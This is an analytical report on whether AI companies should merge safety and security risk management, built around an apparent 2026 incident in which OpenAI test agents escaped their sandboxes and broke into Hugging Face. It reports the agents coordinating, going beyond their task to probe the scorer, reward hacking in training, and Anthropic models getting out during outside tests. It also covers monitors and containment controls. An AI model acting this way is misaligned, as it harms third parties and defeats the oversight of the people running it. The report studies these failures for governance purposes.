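OpenAI (2025) describes three bodies involved in the sign-off. A Safety Advisory Group, which covers misuse, security and misalignment, evaluates risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. Leadership can reject these recommendations, and a board committee on safety and security oversees major releases.

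OpenAI has been rewriting its Preparedness Framework since August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company is applying alignment and security safeguards earlier in development. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* lists monitoring, alignment and security as the three parts of the new approach, which includes a system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the monitoring's computing overhead at about 20 per cent.

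In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges protections by the stage a model has reached. Researchers first contain the model in a sandbox. When staff use it internally, they test its alignment and monitor it closely. After outside release, the company guards against both misuse and misalignment. If the new framework follows this plan, misalignment safeguards will no longer depend on a model's skill at hacking.

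### The frameworks compared

| Framework | One policy | One assessment | One responsible officer | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 35001, for comparison | Yes | One process, with room for separate analyses | No, an advisor advises and top management is responsible | Only for a certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes for AI, with a separate standard for information security | No, one for risk and one for impact | No, top management assigns roles | Only for a certificate |
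| NIST framework | Left to the organization | One process, with separate evaluations of safety and security | No, executives are responsible | Optional |
| EU Code | Yes | One process, repeated for each risk | No, four kinds of responsibility | Outside testing of models, with exceptions |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Yes, plus a compliance framework | One report, with an analysis of each threat | Yes, deciding jointly with the chief executive | Yearly on procedure, sometimes on substance |
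| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | Yes, under revision | Separate for each capability | No, leadership decides on a group's advice | At OpenAI's discretion |

These frameworks often cover accidents, misuse and security in a single policy, but they rarely make a single officer responsible for all three. Most also analyse threats one at a time within a shared process, as the laboratory guidance does. The table records only what the documents require, and a company's staff may work together more or less closely than its framework suggests.

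### How the work changed in 2026

Anthropic began moving people between these fields before the July incidents. In April its security team led a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training for safeguards and security. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

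That same month, Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains models, for about a month. Some of the tasks rewarded cheating, which can make a model more willing to do harm to succeed. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments and fixed them before reinstating them. Anthropic was therefore working hard on both security and alignment, but neither effort properly covered tests run by outside organizations, and the models got out during those tests.

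In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office complained that the first incident went undetected for about three months and that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release checks did not indicate misalignment this severe.

Anthropic's new measures deal with both causes. A classifier now monitors for a model that aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, whether the internet connection was a mistake or the model broke through a barrier. Anthropic also asked outside testers to seal their sandboxes, confirm that each task is solvable, tell the model what is out of bounds and monitor it in real time. In the same post, Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security but concluded that its internal security had not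 contributed. These statements are consistent if the first is about keeping a model contained and the second is about protecting Anthropic's own systems.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The auditor and board committee could examine misuse, misalignment and model security together, but the accord has no legal force, so a company would face no penalty under it for keeping its auditor away from one of these areas.

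At the end of November Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same announcement as a pause in general releases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would make companies assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and regulators could block training as well as release.

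## Whether AI risk management should copy the merger

An AI company could put one department in charge of accidents, misuse and theft, or it could leave each to different specialists. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argued early on that AI risk management needs to cover both safety and security and name each explicitly. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separated the two more sharply, according to whether anyone intends the harm, but also called for one framework to manage them. Both papers wanted specialists to work together, which leaves open who should be in charge. That question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

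### A break-in with no human attacker

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in isolated computing environments, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models, which could act through software tools, found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had told them to.

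METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were trying to pass the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages came from that group. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Most of them already had the required answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got it. The break-in therefore did not improve their scores. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, though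 some refused.

The incident doesn't fit the usual definitions of safety and security well. Lin and colleagues define safety as avoiding unintended harm, including harm from misaligned objectives, so by their definition OpenAI had a safety failure. They define security as resisting intentional attacks, and their examples of attackers are hackers, criminals, states and malicious insiders. Hugging Face was attacked, but not by any of these. Qi and colleagues describe security as protecting a system from malicious outsiders, but these agents also attacked OpenAI's infrastructure from the inside. ISO 35001 would not help either, because its note on biosecurity threats covers only people.

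OpenAI changed how it classified the event as it learned more. In its first notice, posted under "Security" on July 21, it called the event a security incident (OpenAI, 2026). By August the company was drawing separate lessons for security and for alignment, and it acknowledged in its technical report that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly" into either category of incident. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that the event was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

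People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem earlier. The company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May one team noticed an agent exchanging messages and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security alert led responders to one of the tests, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed the weaknesses it had found and the tests restarted on July 7, but by July 8 agents had reached the internet by another route. The leaders of the July response had not understood why the messages mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

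The July repair treated the incident as a software problem. It closed particular holes but left the impossible tasks in the test and didn't change the models' tendency to look for a way around them. An alignment researcher who knew about the May messages and the July outage might have predicted another attempt. That is plausible but unproven, since better isolation could have stopped the agents whatever they were trying to do. The chronology comes from OpenAI alone, because METR's investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents or the company's response. Still, OpenAI has little reason to invent a warning it missed.

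### The case for merging

Safety and security in AI depend on many of the same controls. A sandbox can contain both a faulty program and a misaligned agent, and a log can reveal either a mistake or a theft. Some safety measures also need protection from attack. Qi and colleagues point out that developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but determined users look for jailbreaks that get past the refusals. Lin and colleagues give the example of an emergency shutdown, which becomes useless if someone can disable it.

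OpenAI's monitoring is another shared control. The company uses AI models to read other models' written reasoning and look for signs of trouble, but it did not monitor the July tests this way. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident, when it already knew what to look for.

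AI safety and AI security overlap only partly. Encrypting a model's weights helps protect them from theft, but it doesn't make the model's medical advice more accurate. Safety and security teams can also share a control without merging. Both can set requirements for one sandbox, much as a laboratory can use one card reader to enforce both biosafety and biosecurity access rules.

Supporters of merging also worry that separate teams will leave gaps, and Qi and colleagues cite medical devices as an example. The US Food and Drug Administration already required manufacturers to manage the safety risks of their devices, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress made this a legal requirement. The example supports covering both safety and security, but it is weak evidence for a single department. Manufacturers already had one risk management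 process and could still overlook security because nobody had explicitly named it, and a merged AI department could make the same mistake.

The warnings at OpenAI are better evidence of a gap, since the company had information that did not reach the people who needed it. A single department might have passed it on sooner. But teams within a large department may also seldom talk to each other, and OpenAI already had formal links between teams, including its Safety Advisory Group and a response plan for AI safety incidents, yet knowledge of the problem was not as well shared among its staff.

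Conflicts between the two aims give the best reason to have one decision-maker. Qi and colleagues describe adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples of attacks. This can make the model harder to attack but less accurate on ordinary inputs. Imagine that it cuts the success rate of attacks from 20 to 5 per cent and raises the rate of wrong answers to ordinary questions from 2 to 3 per cent:

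| In one month (illustrative) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, out of 1,000 attempts | 200 | 50 | 150 fewer |
| Wrong answers, out of 1 million ordinary questions | 20,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 more |

The change is worthwhile only if a successful attack does, on average, at least 67 times as much harm as a wrong answer. A security team that counted only attacks would approve it and a safety team that counted only wrong answers would reject it, so somebody has to compare the two harms.

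One executive can oversee safety and security without merging the two departments, provided that both give the executive their figures before the decision. The executive may be under pressure to release a product, so each department also needs a way to take a serious objection to the board.

### The case for keeping them apart

Accidents and attacks call for different methods because attackers adapt. Lin and colleagues give the example of Alice sending Bob a message with a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. If noise on the line changes the message, the checksum no longer matches and Bob notices. But an attacker can change the message and calculate a new checksum, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to protect against attacks.

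Qi and colleagues express the difference mathematically. Let *θ* be the design of a model and its safeguards, *x* an input, and *L*(*θ*, *x*) the harm that results. To reduce accidents, developers choose the design with the lowest average harm over the inputs they expect:

- min over *θ* of E[*L*(*θ*, *x*)]

To resist attackers, they choose the design whose worst case is least bad:

- min over *θ* of max over *x* of *L*(*θ*, *x*)

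If an input that causes a failure appears once in a million ordinary requests, it hardly affects the average failure rate, but an attacker who discovers it can use it every time.

Attackers can also try again. In the adversarial training example, each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success after the training. If attempts are independent, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^50). Before the training, success was practically certain. The training therefore does much more to stop casual attackers than persistent ones. A monthly count of failed attempts would not show this difference.

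This is a good reason for separate analyses, as Sandia concluded for laboratories, but two analysts can use different methods and still work for the same manager. The difference also doesn't match the usual boundary between safety and security. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety, yet OpenAI's agents found a new route to the internet after the security team closed an old one. A company that used average-case methods for everything it called safety would underestimate the danger from such agents. It would do better to ask whether the source of a risk can adapt than whether a human intended the harm.

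A merger could also make AI developers less open. As with laboratory incident reports, sharing lessons about safety can reveal weaknesses in security. According to Qi and colleagues, the United States often found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than nuclear security techniques, because sharing security techniques could expose vulnerabilities in its own systems. A merged AI department might apply the stricter limits on sharing security information to everything, and other developers would then learn less about training mistakes they could avoid.

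The public needs a lot of detail to judge whether a company has fixed such a mistake. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs encouraged the bad behaviour and whether the planned remedies would fix the causes. OpenAI showed that some openness is compatible with security. It privately told the developer of the affected software about a flaw in early July, then published its technical report in late August.

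Commercial secrecy limited METR's report too. OpenAI could remove any non-public information and, citing intellectual property, allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR stated that the company had removed nothing else important to its conclusions without the report noting it. Separating safety from security would not have avoided these limits. A company can judge whether each document could help an attacker, regardless of which department wrote it.

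Separate terms may matter more in diplomacy. Qi and colleagues note that Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both safety and security. Negotiators could sign an agreement on AI "safety" and later discover that only one side thought it covered protection against attacks. They can avoid this by listing the risks they mean, and a similar list would help a company with a merged policy.

Finally, one profession may crowd out the other. Qi and colleagues searched a technical report on a language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. None of the five referred to the security of AI. A word count is weak evidence, since a developer can discuss attacks as "jailbreaks" or "red teaming" without using that word. But the concern is reasonable, because biosafety titles also outnumber biosecurity ones in guidance on merged laboratory roles.

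Some recent papers also approach AI risk from only one side, either safety or security. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explicitly takes a safety perspective, while *Security-First AI* (2025) separates security, which protects a system against attack, from safety, which includes accountability and alignment. A paper can reasonably concentrate on one subject, but a company that based its whole programme on either paper would need advice on the other subject.

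Separate departments don't guarantee a fair balance between safety and security, because a company can underfund one of them or ignore its advice. Security could also dominate a merged AI department, especially after a break-in, when executives want vulnerabilities fixed quickly. Giving each field its own budget and a seat at the meeting where the company decides what to release would protect it better than giving it a separate department.

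### Where the comparison with laboratories breaks down

Anthropic borrowed only the grading of containment from biology for its AI Safety Levels, so they provide little evidence about whether combined biorisk management would work for AI. Some parts of combined biorisk management depend on facts about pathogens that are not true of AI models.

A virus can escape by accident, but it has no goals, so laboratories can treat the virus as the hazard and anyone who might steal or deliberately release it as the threat. A misaligned AI system can be both hazard and threat, as the July incident showed. This strengthens the case for cooperation between the people who understand how training shaped a model and the people who know how intruders get around controls. But a company that copied ISO's definitions would need to widen "threat" to include AI systems as well as people.

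It would also need to reconsider controls that rely on people acting independently. The WHO suggests having two employees remove dangerous material together. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of going along with a theft, and they decide independently, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000. A company that uses one copy of a model to check another can't assume the same independence, because the copies have had the same training. If they always behaved alike, the chance that both would go along would still be 1 in 100. OpenAI's agents did not all behave alike, but hundreds joined the attack within days, far more than the number of technicians a laboratory would expect to turn dishonest at the same time.

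Another difference is where the harm happens. ISO wrote its biorisk standard for organizations that handle hazardous biological material themselves. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) similarly describes biorisk frameworks as centred on practices at facilities and on monitoring certain materials and techniques. But much AI misuse involves customers who never enter the developer's building or hold its model weights. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, argue that the danger depends partly on the user's expertise, intentions and access to laboratory tools and materials, and they want everyone involved in AI for biology to share responsibility. A developer can't control who buys laboratory equipment, even with a management system that merges safety and security well.

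The nearest laboratory equivalent to screening AI requests is checking who has asked for a sample. A laboratory that gets a few requests a month can telephone each applicant, but an AI company can't do this with millions of requests. Suppose customers send 10 million a day, of which 10 are part of a plan to cause serious harm. A filter that catches 90 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent ones would flag 9 harmful requests and about 10,000 innocent ones. Reviewers would read more than 1,000 innocent requests for every harmful one. The company could reduce the work by looking for patterns across an account's requests, but that takes different skills from guarding a freezer or a server.

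Model weights also differ from living material in how much a thief must take. An inventory can miss the theft of either, but a drop of culture is enough for a thief. A thousandth of a model's weights is nearly useless by itself, which gives the security team an advantage. If the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and only 10 gigabytes a day can leave the network without an explanation, a thief who stays under that limit needs 100 days to take them all.

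Once a complete copy of the weights is outside the company, the advantage disappears. A thief can make unlimited perfect copies without the cell cultures or skill that a virus might require, and a company that publishes its weights can't recall them. Even inside a company, copies are hard to track. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research models behind the incident by July 23. It then found another version from the same family running and shut that down on July 29. A laboratory can also overlook a box of vials, but it can't produce another full stock in minutes, as a company can by copying a file.

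### Four cases under three designs

An AI company can organise its risk management in at least three ways. Under full merger, one department with one head assesses every risk by the same method. Under full separation, a safety department handles the behaviour of models, a security department protects the company's systems, and each has its own policy and managers. Under joint governance, specialists analyse theft, misuse and misalignment separately, but they share a policy, an incident process and a decision-maker.

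| Case | Full merger | Full separation | Joint governance with separate analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The single department owns the case but may rate theft as if it were a random fault | Security owns it but may not know which models would be most dangerous in a thief's hands | Security owns it and learns from the other specialists what a thief could do, but all of them may underrate an insider |
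| Harmful use by a customer | The single department owns it but may be satisfied with a low average failure rate | Nobody clearly owns it, so a user who gets past the model's refusals may escape notice | A misuse lead owns it, but a user who spreads requests over several accounts may escape notice |
| An agent exceeding its authority | The single department owns it but may look only for the kind of cause its head knows best | Security closes the hole, safety studies the model, and both may miss the pattern | An incident lead owns it and can stop the work, but may act too late if staff don't pass on early signs |
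| A training error | The single department owns it but may neglect it after a dramatic attack | Safety owns it but may mistake sabotage for an accident | An alignment lead owns it and asks security to check for tampering, but may miss sabotage that leaves no trace |

Keeping safety and security separate works reasonably well for preventing the theft of weights, which is ordinary security work. The main danger is that a security department might give its best protection to the wrong model, such as the product that earns the most money. The model that did most of the damage in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Specialists who had tested such a model could explain why a thief might want it.

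Responsibility for harmful use by a customer is harder to assign. A safety team trains the model to refuse and a security team guards the servers, but a customer can prompt the model into complying without breaching the servers. Lin and colleagues would call this a security failure, while Qi and colleagues consider it a problem for both fields. Companies may not face legal pressure to settle the question. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US developer could be liable if it had no safeguards, but might escape liability if it followed good practice and a user got around them. A company should therefore make someone responsible for misuse without waiting for a court to require it.

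When an agent exceeds its authority, the company needs to act before it understands the cause. Under full separation, security staff might hesitate to stop an experiment that belongs to researchers, and the researchers might assume that someone else will handle an intrusion alert. A merged department could act faster, but its response might depend on its head's background. A head from security might repair the sandbox and restart the work, which is roughly what happened in early July, while one from alignment research might retrain the model and leave the sandbox vulnerable.

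Training errors can cause the other problems. In one training task, an OpenAI agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more often as one training run went on, and this run contributed to the model that led the break-in. If the safety and security departments were fully separate, the safety department would handle the flawed reward and the security department would handle the break-in. Someone would have to compare their records to see that the flawed reward had helped to cause the break-in.

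In principle, joint governance handles these cases best, but it depends on people passing information to each other. A general duty to cooperate would probably not have been enough at OpenAI, where staff had noticed the messages in May. The company is now writing more specific rules on what staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. After a severe alert, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI still describes its security and alignment work separately, so it seems to be moving towards joint governance rather than a full merger.

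Laboratories that follow the biorisk standards can still have separate plans, as the certified laboratory in Armenia does with its two. An AI company that put all its risk management under one department and one method would be combining more than the laboratories it was copying.

A company with only one specialist has to combine its safety and security work. It can still do two separate analyses, one of likely mistakes and one of ways to get around each safeguard, and pay an outsider to check the one its specialist knows less about.

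### Two linked standards for road vehicles

The car industry offers another model, with separate standards for safety and cybersecurity that require contact between specialists in the two fields. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers functional safety, which means preventing harm from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO/SAE 21434, which ISO and the engineering association SAE International published in 2021, covers cybersecurity.

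Each standard assesses risk differently. For functional safety, engineers consider how badly a fault could injure someone, how often vehicles are in situations where it would matter, and whether the driver could stay in control. For cybersecurity, they consider how much damage an attack could do and how feasible it is. For example, a brake fault that is dangerous only on icy mountain roads gets a lower safety rating because cars are seldom on such roads. But Lin and colleagues mention the danger of a hacker disabling the brakes remotely, and a hacker who can do that can wait until the car is on an icy mountain road.

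Both standards require companies to maintain communication between safety and cybersecurity specialists. ISO/SAE 21434 also counts injuries to road users among the possible effects of an attack, so the two groups have something definite to discuss. For example, the car may need to check that a braking command is genuine, and the check takes time. At 30 metres a second, the car travels another 30 centimetres during a 10-millisecond delay. Cybersecurity engineers can design the check, but they need safety engineers to tell them how much delay is acceptable.

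AI developers could copy this arrangement for stolen weights and most training errors, since each problem clearly falls to one group of specialists. It would help less with an agent that exceeds its authority, because the agent may look for a way around a fix, unlike a faulty brake. Communication may also be too slow. A car maker's specialists could keep in touch through a monthly meeting, but OpenAI's agents were back on the internet about a day after the tests restarted. AI companies would therefore also need to give someone the authority to stop work immediately, as CEN's agreement does for the biorisk management advisor.
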